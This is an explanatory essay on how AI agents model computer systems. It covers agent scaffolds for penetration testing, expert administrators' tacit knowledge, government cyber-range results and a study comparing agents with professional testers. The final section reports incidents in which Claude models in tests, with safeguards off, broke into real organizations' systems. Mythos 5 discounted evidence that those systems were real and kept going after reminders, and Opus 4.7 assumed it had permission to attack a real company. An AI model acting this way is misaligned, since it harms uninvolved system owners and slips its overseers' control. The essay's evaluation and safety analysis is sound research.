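| Language model with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Added tools and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Added difficulty estimates and a search tree | 77% | 11 | 3 |
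| Added external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The external memory consists of a state store and a program that selects which entries the model sees. Adding it led to a gain of one machine, which could be chance because results varied by about one machine between trials. The gain of one company host is more convincing, because the full system took over the same four hosts in all three trials. Memory also added eight percentage points on the web tasks, which is odd because those tasks are so short that there should be little to forget. Part of the benefit may have come from showing the model less text.

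In Singer and colleagues' system, Incalmo, a language model chooses broad tasks, such as surveying a subnet, and ordinary programs carry them out. One service keeps a database of what the system has learned about the network, and another uses it to work out possible routes. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo reached at least one target in 37 of 40 simulated networks, compared with 3 for the best earlier system. None of the networks had active defenders.

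Singer and colleagues then tested reduced versions of Incalmo on ten of the networks with ten different models. When the planner couldn't consult the two services, it succeeded in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. This understates the value of the store, because the programs that carried out the tasks still used it. Agents also needed a reliable way to act on an accurate record. When the planner kept the services but had to choose from 19 low-level actions instead of the broad tasks, no model succeeded in any network.

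The agents also needed to consult the state stored outside the model. In many runs, the planner reached one target and stopped, although a query would have shown that other routes remained. In another run, an agent using the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 took over the same 15 web servers twice, wasting 35 minutes.

Intentest, the system that Wang and colleagues built around their graph, solved 30 of 34 web security tasks. VulnBot solved 15, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, solved 14. All three used the same language model. Of the 12 hardest tasks, Intentest solved 9, VulnBot solved 3 and Claude Code solved none. The graph may not explain the whole gap between Intentest and VulnBot, because they also organize their work differently and use different tools. Wang and colleagues could not remove the graph without rebuilding the system, and they call their evidence for it "corroborating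 rather than conclusive".

Intentest also has a separate part that recommends the next step by comparing the graph with past cases. Without it, Intentest still solved the same tasks, but its successful runs took an average of 11 rounds instead of 7, and 18.3 instead of 9.4 on the hardest tasks. Experience from other networks therefore helped it find a route in fewer rounds but did not let it solve any more tasks.

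For the experiment in *Thinking in Graphs*, dos Santos wrote a graph of 48 points by hand and queried the database for a route from an initial finding to the goal. The answer took about 54 tokens, while the full record took about 3,500, a saving of 98%. These figures are estimates from character counts for a single query, and the experiment did not measure an agent's success. It shows that a graph database can return a compact answer, but the answer's quality depends on the graph's. Dos Santos leaves the problem of getting a language model to build a correct graph from raw output for later work.

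*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) reports that shared memory raised subtask completion by 12.3 percentage points for one older agent, 13.7 for a second and 4.2 for a third. These gains look more like shares of a total than independent results, because for each agent the starting score and the gains from five different additions sum to exactly 100%. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to do that three times.

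### Whether a store can replace a world model

An agent that can write down everything it learns about a network might seem to need no world model of its own. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. To get to a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

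Their argument depends on how Otto uses the notebook. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what it says. An agent that forgets to query its store doesn't use it that way. An agent that always trusts its store can be misled in a guarded network, because its opponents can write to the store too.

Clark and Chalmers's argument supports replacing memory with an external store, but it doesn't show that a store can replace prediction. Even if Otto's notebook correctly records where the museum is, he can't use it to predict what will happen if he steps into traffic on the way. Similarly, a record that server 7's disk is 94% full isn't enough to predict what an update will do to the server.

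Some actions can replace prediction. David Kirsh, the critic of Brooks's robots, and Paul Maglio studied people playing Tetris, a computer game about fitting falling shapes together. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994) reports that players often rotated a shape just to see how it would fit. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose a button, while imagining the rotation takes about a second. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action because its purpose is to make the problem easier to think about.

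An agent also takes an epistemic action when it runs a program on a copy to see what the program does, and it can save the result in its store. But unlike a Tetris player, who can easily turn the shape back, an agent can't always undo what it tries on a live system.

Arguably, the store holds the current state while the language model supplies the rules for how that state changes. Two failures fit this view. Incalmo failed in three networks that it needed to scan from both outside and inside, and its planner didn't seem to account for the same scan giving different results from different places. PentestGPT v2 failed on one of the 13 machines because a service there used a custom protocol with no public documentation. It could record that the service existed but couldn't predict how it would respond, and it dropped that approach after three failed attempts.

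A store outside the model can also hold rules. Each link in dos Santos's graph records that a finding makes some step possible, or that a step produces a certain credential. These links are predictions about what an action would do, and the database can combine several into a route that nobody wrote down. Notes from earlier runs worked similarly in Long and colleagues' ALFWorld simulation, and made it more accurate.

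If a world model is anything in an agent that predicts the next state, and the scaffold is part of the agent, then a graph like this is part of the world model. A person worked out the links in dos Santos's experiment, but in a live network the language model would often have to do so. Much of the prediction then happens when the agent writes an entry instead of when it chooses an action. This can help because the agent can check each link once and reuse it many times, but a wrong prediction can mislead the agent each time it is reused.

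### Whether stronger models still need elaborate stores

Better models have already made some older scaffolds less useful. The five systems that Deng and colleagues ran solved between 27% and 39% of the web tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The best system's lead over the worst halved in relative terms, from 44% to about 22%, but only fell from 12 to 9 percentage points.

Deng and colleagues say that the gap between systems on the 13 machines shrank from two machines to one. That comparison excludes Cochise, which specializes in company networks and took over four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two to four.

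On the web tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 54% with only a command line, about as many as it solved with the older scaffolds (50% to 61%). Techniques designed to make up for weaker models apparently no longer added much. But GPT-5.2 solved 85% with PentestGPT v2, so a better scaffold could still make a large difference with a stronger model.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found a smaller benefit from structure. They built three agents with increasingly separate planning and checking, and gave each one three attempts at 30 web tasks. With GPT-5, each agent solved 19 tasks at least once. With the older GPT-4.1, the simplest agent solved only 9. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19, with only one attempt at each task. More structure mainly made the results more consistent. The simplest agent solved 12 tasks on all three attempts, and the most structured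 solved 16. All three agents kept their history in the context window and summarized it when it grew too long, so this experiment provides little evidence about external stores in particular.

Some models no longer need Incalmo on some networks. Anthropic had reported that no model it tested completed a multistage attack on any of ten networks without Incalmo. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks using only standard tools, though it made no progress on five of nine. Incalmo supplies ready-made actions as well as a store, so the improvement could come from better commands rather than better memory.

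A stronger model is more likely to remove the need for a complicated store than the need for any records. Coding agents such as Claude Code can already keep their own notes in files. *Thinking in Graphs* also says that a graph is not worth the trouble for a single host with a handful of findings. Records become more useful when several agents share the work, when a task continues after a session ends, or when the history no longer fits in the context window. None of these comparisons used the strongest models of late 2026, so the point where a plain notes file is no longer enough has probably changed.

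### Maps and sensors

Robots keep external records too, but a map of a kitchen leaves out much more than a copy of a server's settings. The copy can match the original character for character, and an agent can compare the two later to see what has changed. A map may show where every cupboard is without showing which plates are wet, heavy or cracked, and a camera may miss these details too.

A robot also has to work out where it is on the map. If it is wrong by half a meter, it can miss a cupboard even when the map shows the cupboard in the right place. A software agent can usually look up the name of the machine it is on, but language models can still lose track of which machine that is. On long tasks, VulnBot sometimes confused its own machine with the target and searched the wrong one.

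Physical state is easier to track in some ways. Walls rarely move, so a map of them stays accurate much longer than a list of working passwords. Objects can also serve as their own record. An agent loading a dishwasher can see which racks still have room, while an agent updating 20 servers has to query each one or rely on its notes.

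## What expert operators know about their systems

Computer system administrators keep notes and diagrams, but experienced ones usually know things that aren't in them, such as which alarms to ignore and which server to restart first. This is surprising because the field's programs, settings and logs are all text. If experts depend on knowledge that nobody can write down, a language model that has processed every document about a system could still lack part of the world model it needs.

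Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not stated, or cannot fully state, in words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the idea in the 1960s with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't say how they do it. The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished knowledge that people haven't written down from knowledge that is hard to put into words. People leave some things unwritten because they want to keep them secret or don't realize that anyone needs to be told. Other knowledge is hard to put into words because it depends on the body, like balancing on a bicycle, or on belonging to a community, like knowing how cyclists and drivers in a particular city treat each other.

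Both kinds occur in computer security, where incident responders deal with break-ins and other emergencies. Jisc, which runs the network that British universities use, describes responders as wary of sharing sensitive information with newcomers. They could write that information down if they chose to. Jisc also says that people learn the work beyond the basics by doing it, and that responders could not simply write down what they know.

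### Naur's theory in the programmer's head

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding rather than the program. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why it is written that way, and how to change it when the world changes.

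Naur gave two cases as evidence. In the first, one group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Another group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. They had the code, full documentation and written discussions of the design. Yet they proposed several major patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, and they overlooked features that the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original group's help. About ten years later, the old structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

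The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed and repaired it had worked on it full time for years. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and training but regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

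Naur thought that a programmer's theory of a program could not be written down, even in principle. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He held that no list of criteria can capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the likeness between two faces or tunes. He concluded that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", though he also made the weaker claim that attempts to do so are costly and likely to produce a somewhat different theory. Barn and Clark describe the understanding Naur wanted programmers to acquire as tacit knowledge.

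Two cases from Naur's own experience and that of his acquaintances are thin evidence for such a strong conclusion. The comparison with faces is also weaker now, because computers have learned to recognize faces from examples, without anyone writing down the criteria. If Naur was right about resemblance, a rulebook is not enough, but a machine might still learn what the rulebook leaves out. Finding enough examples would be difficult, though, because a company's payroll system may exist in only one copy, while there are millions of photographs of faces.

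### What administrators and security analysts track

*Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies*, by Haber and Bailey, draws on four years of research at IBM. Researchers made 16 visits to six sites and usually filmed administrators at work. The films were useful because administrators' accounts of what they did didn't always match what the researchers saw.

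One database administrator's expertise was more in knowing where her memory and attention might fail than in remembering her system exactly. She looked after 25,000 tables with eight-letter names, many of them similar, and always copied the names from her instructions. She could spend a week rehearsing a change on three increasingly realistic test systems, and before a risky command she and a colleague would ask each other, "are you sure?" Even so, she once stopped the wrong process because she had read its number from the wrong line.

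Another administrator spent hours investigating the wrong server. He had confused two settings that controlled traffic in different directions and were several hundred lines apart in a configuration file. The error message showed that a server was unreachable but not which one. In one two-and-a-half-hour stretch, he spent 90% of his time talking to other people and only 6% working on the system itself. Most of his colleagues knew the system only through his descriptions, so they shared his misunderstanding, but the person who found the answer could look at the machines directly.

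Maglio, Kandogan and Haber explain in *Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Computer-System Administration* that expertise about large systems is divided among many people and organizations. Administrators therefore have to track what their colleagues know as well as what the machines are doing.

Security analysts have a similar problem, because much of their work is sorting real attacks from false alarms. In *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness*, D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues (2005) interviewed and observed 41 analysts at seven organizations in industry and the US Department of Defense. In *The real work of computer network defense analysts*, D'Amico and Whitley (2008) used the same method, cognitive task analysis, to record what data the department's analysts used and what decisions they made with it. Analysts look for patterns in the times, addresses and ports of suspicious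 traffic, according to *Visual Discovery in Computer Network Defense* (D'Amico, Goodall and colleagues, 2011).

Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, in *I know my network*, distinguish common expertise, which applies to any network, from situated expertise, which applies to only one. A login from Brazil at 3 a.m. may be an attack on one company but routine at another with an office in São Paulo. A university security administrator whom Haber and Bailey followed dismissed most of his alerts because he knew the machines involved. A language model may have acquired much of the common expertise from its training data, but it has to get the situated expertise from the network or the people who run it.

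### How reverse engineers test their guesses

Reverse engineers work out what a program does without its original source code, its internal documentation or help from its authors, which comes close to attempting what Naur called impossible. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 reverse engineers to repeat a recent piece of work while sharing their screens, so that the researchers could see habits that experts might not think to mention.

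All 16 began with little or no idea of how the program was organized. They first looked for clues to its general purpose, such as the text it contained. They then scanned the parts that seemed important and formed guesses about them. Finally, they tested the guesses and used the results to form new ones. Thirteen of them ran the program under chosen conditions to see whether it did what they expected. Nobody read more than 50 lines of code one by one.

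Participants based many of their guesses on past experience. One saw code that counted from 0 to 51 and a variable called "hold", and realized that the program was dealing cards for poker. Another thought he recognized an encryption method called Blowfish. He downloaded a public version and planned to run both programs on a file of zeros to see whether the one he was studying used standard Blowfish or an altered form.

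Some of their expectations were about people. One participant used a tool that translates machine code into a more readable form but sometimes makes mistakes. If its output seemed to contain an endless loop, he suspected the tool was wrong, because programmers rarely write anything so odd.

The reverse engineers recovered parts of a theory from a program alone, but this took between several hours and several weeks, and most of them wanted something narrower than Naur had in mind. Someone looking for a single flaw doesn't need to know how best to extend the program ten years later. They also couldn't keep everything in memory. Of the 16, 14 took notes, and one said he could usually hold two operations on a variable in his head and would write down anything longer.

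### How engineers diagnosed an outage at Etsy

Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, studied an outage at a large online marketplace to find the rules of thumb its engineers used. The marketplace was Etsy, according to a summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020). In December 2014, Etsy's personalized homepage stopped working and showed everyone the same popular items. Allspaw used chat messages, the graphs the engineers had looked at, their code changes, and interviews to reconstruct what eight of them had thought and done.

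The first reports came at 1:06 p.m. By 1:18 the engineers had noticed that a request for the page's sidebar data had become very slow, and by 1:32 they had traced the errors to one closed shop. They suspected the part of the page that displays featured shops, but at 1:36 they found that a post on Etsy's blog linked to the closed shop, and they turned to the part of the sidebar that displays blog posts. Etsy's software normally saved the replies to such requests for reuse, but it did not save errors, so every visit to the page sent another full request for the missing shop. The engineers took down the post, and by 2:15 the sidebar was back without its blog section.

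The operators considered five explanations and looked for evidence for or against each. Allspaw found that they first checked whether the latest change to the software could have caused the problem. If not, they widened the search, favoring explanations that resembled a difficult past incident or any recent one. When they changed code, they trusted a colleague's review more than automated tests.

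Allspaw counts these rules as tacit knowledge, but he could state them in a few sentences, which suggests they were only unwritten. A newcomer could memorize them in a minute but would still have no past incidents to compare with a new one.

### How a log collector froze a server

Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University formed a group called SNAFUcatchers to study how engineers keep online services running. The group's *Winter storm STELLA* describes a March 2017 meeting where the companies presented three incidents that their engineers had contained. In one, a normally reliable system of several servers became extremely slow to start. The table shows how the engineers' view of the problem could have changed, with the second column reconstructed from what they did.

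| What the engineers found | What they could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|
| On the main server, even listing the files in a folder takes minutes | Something is wrong with this server |
| The servers and the network all look normal | A backup server may avoid the problem |
| The backup works at first, then slows down too | The cause is probably outside the main server |
| Logstash, a separate program that collects logs, accepts the main server's messages only now and then | A problem in the log collector may be holding up the server |
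| The system starts once they stop Logstash | The log collector was the obstruction |

The main server sent its log messages to Logstash. When Logstash couldn't keep up, the waiting messages filled a buffer on the server, and the server's own logging began to stall. This would normally have done little harm, but the server also ran snoopy, a program that recorded every command for auditors and incident reviews. Each command, including those the engineers typed to investigate the delay, had to wait until snoopy gave up trying to write to the stalled log.

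The engineers had presumably pictured the log collector as a place that received information and affected nothing, and they did not consider it as a cause until late in the incident. To correct their mental model, they had to add a link from the collector back to the server: if the collector stalls, commands on the main server can freeze. That link fits in one sentence, but even a perfect description of each program would not have included it unless somebody had thought about how the two interact.

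In another incident, engineers changed an installation recipe to put the newest version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages, on one test server. They believed that setting up one server could not affect the others. But an automatic process picked up the new recipe and began installing that version on several hundred servers, where it failed to start. The site kept running on a few servers that still had the old version because their update process was broken.

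The remaining team never fully learned what had gone wrong. Its service for building and testing software kept failing, and restarting it helped only briefly. The team came to suspect a message server hosted by an outside company. The company's console showed that the server was healthy, and the company said it was not to blame. The team moved to a new message server anyway, and the service recovered.

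### What a faulty mental model is good for

All three incidents surprised people who knew the systems well, and SNAFUcatchers describe the experts' mental models as "incomplete, fragmented". The incidents don't show how often such models are wrong in ordinary work, because the companies chose cases where something had gone wrong. One participant said of engineers, "our skill is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately."

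Even a faulty mental model can save an engineer a great deal of time. Suppose a fault could be in any of 40 parts of a system and each takes five minutes to check. An engineer with no idea where to look will need about 20 checks on average, or an hour and 40 minutes. Another engineer uses her mental model to pick five suspects, and the fault is among them 80% of the time. If she checks those first and then the rest, she will need seven checks on average, or 35 minutes.

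This works only if the list of 40 includes the real cause and the engineer reads the checks correctly. In the Logstash incident, the engineers left the real cause off their list for a long time. The administrator who had confused two settings had plenty of evidence, but he interpreted it using the same mistaken model that had caused the problem. Some checks are also dangerous. At Etsy, the engineers twice changed the live site without waiting for automatic tests to finish, which requires some confidence about what the change will do.

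The experts' reliance on mental models is good evidence that running software requires world modeling. They succeed even with faulty models, which suggests that a model can be incomplete as long as it leads to a useful next test and the experts give it up when the test fails. *dear researchers* (June 2026), an account by someone who does this work, says that nobody understands the whole of a modern system. Companies divide software among teams so that each engineer has less to understand, but an incident can involve several teams' software.

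None of this makes software more or less demanding than the physical world. *Controlling a process we don't understand* compares running cloud services to flying aircraft, operating power stations and giving anesthesia. People in all these jobs control something too complicated to understand fully, and they rely on displays that may be ambiguous. Unlike anesthetists, software engineers can rehearse on a copy of the system they work on, as the database administrator did.

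### How much of this knowledge reaches text

Expertise that many operators share is written down fairly often. The administrators that Haber and Bailey watched looked up error messages on Google rather than on the manufacturers' own search engines, partly because Google also found discussions on other sites. Four of the 16 reverse engineers used question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. One of them said that for obscure functions you have to hope that somebody has already asked. Language models are typically trained on public discussions like these.

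Knowledge of a particular system is harder to find. Many companies review each incident and file a report, but SNAFUcatchers found that few people read the old ones. The reports concentrate on technical details and seldom cover matters such as staffing or deadlines. Companies also treat them as private, and the versions they publish leave out most of what their engineers learned. Written procedures such as checklists can look clear in the office but mislead people during a real emergency.

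An AI agent working inside a company could read every old report before starting on a new incident, which busy engineers don't do. It could also learn from command histories and chat logs, which can contain habits that experts would forget to mention, though they leave out what people say in person. Researchers can also deliberately record experts at work. *RE-mind* (2022) collected more than 16,000 minutes of activity from 72 novice and expert reverse engineers as they analyzed two unfamiliar programs.

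In work from 2026, language models learned some operating knowledge from such traces. Recorded interactions helped the Qwen team's model predict how a mail server would behave, and notes from recorded runs helped make the ALFWorld simulator more accurate. But both environments are small and fairly stable, and learning them falls far short of knowing a company's network as well as its longest-serving administrator does.

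Bodily skill is tacit in a different way. Naur compared learning a program's theory to learning a musical instrument, because both take practice under guidance. But a pianist can't play a difficult passage just from hearing a perfect description of it, while an engineer who hears that a stalled log collector can freeze a server can use that fact immediately. Collins suggested that written instructions for riding a bicycle fail partly because the rider has no time to follow them. They might work on the Moon, where a bicycle would fall more slowly. A robot whose grip on a wet plate is slipping also has too little time to follow instructions, whereas an agent diagnosing a server can usually stop and read.

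## How AI agents perform in network intrusion tests

An intruder usually lacks the knowledge that a network's own engineers have built up over years, so it has to find out which machines exist, which accounts matter and how each system responds. AI agents were poor at this in 2024. By late 2026 the best of them could take over a well-secured test network on every completed attempt, though no security team was defending it.

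### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before and after release, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network of about 20 hosts in four subnets. An AI agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, mostly in a fixed order, ending with stealing data.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026. The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, and the AI Security Institute estimated that this run covered only about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole range. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, puts the human time at 20 hours instead.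 If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, the difference between the two estimates amounts to about two months of progress.

The table shows how far several models got with different limits on the number of tokens they could use in one attempt.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps, of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
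| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (mid-2026) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Agents did better with larger token budgets. Each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The person running the test needed no special skill to get this improvement.

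Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. The AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models reliably. Two models that both had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But GPT-5.5's result did show that the progress was not limited to one family of models, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted.

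The Beijing company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3 and has since released its weights, so other people can run it on their own computers. According to TechInformed, US and British government evaluators found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model, and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, a model from February.

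Cooling Tower is a smaller, seven-step range whose target is an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. The newest models in the 2024–2026 comparison averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past three. Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so its failure doesn't show that it has trouble with machinery. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

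If ignorance of the physical world limited agents in network intrusion, an industrial cyber range would be a natural place to see it. But even completing every step of an attack there is weak evidence that a model understands machinery, because an agent can learn which commands a control system accepts without being able to predict what a real pump or boiler will do over the next hour.

Neither range had active defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

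### Zero Energy

The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no route planted for the agent to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

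*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, which has three separate directories of accounts and machines for the company's offices, system management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the machines blocks some attacks automatically. An agent starts on its own machine, connected to the network but without an account on it. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and the institute gave the models no guidance on how.

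| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though the institute thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only about one time in 20.

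GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took nearly three times as long. If defenders take a day on average to notice an intruder, the attacker's chance of finishing before being noticed falls from 80% for the fastest run to about 53% for a typical one.

Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months people spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a network with breaking into it. A fair comparison would need human attackers on the same network.

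The institute observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses about the secured services, designing experiments to test them, and combining what they learned from different systems. The models also built new tools or repaired existing ones, and they drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. These observations do not measure how often the models' predictions were right.

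The test differed from an attack on a real company in several ways, and not all of them favored the attacker.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No person or AI system responded to the intrusion | Easier, because nobody changed the network or shut the agent out |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier than with the public version, which may refuse |
| A misconfigured router exposed protected internal services | Easier, because the agent could skip the first stage of the break-in |
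| One Windows protection was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| The agent had no internet access | Harder, because it could not look anything up |
| No human guided the agent | Probably harder |

Because of the router error, the test provides little evidence about how well agents can break in from outside. The institute treats the agents as having started with a foothold inside the network, even though they had no passwords. It plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version. The goal was also narrow, and reaching it doesn't show that an agent could stay unnoticed for weeks or do serious damage. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve them.

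The results support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that, without human help, can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, which fits that model's failures on Zero Energy.

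### AI agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusual test of AI agents on a network that people were using. The network belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for security flaws, each using an account with a student's permissions. The models are from 2025 and much weaker than the Astra models, but the study compares them directly with people.

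The researchers built a scaffold called ARTEMIS. Its supervising model assigns tasks to other models, keeps notes, and has another part of the system check findings before submitting them. The researchers ran one version on GPT-5 and another on a mix of models, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Participants earned points based on how severe each flaw was and how much skill it took to find and exploit. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run.

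| Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring. The third professional found more valid flaws than ARTEMIS, and more severe ones, but scored lower because those flaws took less skill. The winner had studied the network from outside before the official start, which gave them some of the local knowledge an intruder normally lacks.

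The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Incalmo had done well in simulated networks with a different model, but it found nothing in the university's live network. It stalled while surveying the network, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid task structure.

ARTEMIS also misread the state of the network more often than people did. In one case it reported that it had logged in because the server replied that the request had succeeded, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login form again and known that the attempt had failed.

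Graphical interfaces were also a problem for ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool by using its web interface. ARTEMIS had trouble with the interface, reported some minor flaws in the tool and moved on. But working through text helped it once, when browsers refused to load the web page of an outdated server. The professionals gave up on the server, while both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and found a flaw.

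To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some vulnerabilities, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four that people had found. It found each one with at least one level of hint. It could therefore find vulnerabilities once it was told roughly what to look for, and its main weakness was recognizing that something was worth investigating.

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, which the paper compares with $60 for a professional. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional in 2025. Its advantage was that it could investigate several machines at once. ARTEMIS ran up to eight models in parallel, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

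The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the live network was not defended as it would be against a real intruder. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks, and ten professionals are too few for firm conclusions about the profession.

### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

Test networks should have no connection to anybody else's systems. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which that separation failed and Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in these tests.

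In July, Anthropic said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they falsely believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a closer look, it concluded that this explanation had been too generous. It instead blamed the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their biased reasoning, which discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed other copies of the model, without any context, each reply that Mythos 5 had received from the systems around it. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled its evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It had attributed the evidence to a simulation in 72% and had not addressed whether the evidence was real in the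 rest.

An agent can't directly observe whether its surroundings are real, so it should update its belief as evidence comes in. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in the real world as in a simulation. It should become 98% sure that its surroundings are real. But an agent that expects a good simulation to look exactly like the real world will consider each piece equally likely in both, and will stay 95% sure that it is in a simulation. Some of this caution is reasonable, because designers put realistic details into cyber ranges. Mythos 5 took it much further and never ran a systematic test.

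A false belief does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did, though. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real and reran the model from a point just before it committed to its most harmful plan. The share of runs in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its exercise in about 45% of runs, as before. When a message explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, the model always dropped its original route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

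Having already continued also seems to have made Mythos 5 more likely to keep going. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave other systems alone, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns, but it stopped in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete copy of it. It stopped when it realized its error, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target in its instructions. It misunderstood what the people running the test wanted, so better knowledge of computers would not have corrected the error.

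In five places, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. It was probably right, because a server answers a request in the same way in either case. An agent's world model can therefore be accurate enough to complete an intrusion without including whether the server is real, even though that determines whether the intrusion harms the server's owners.

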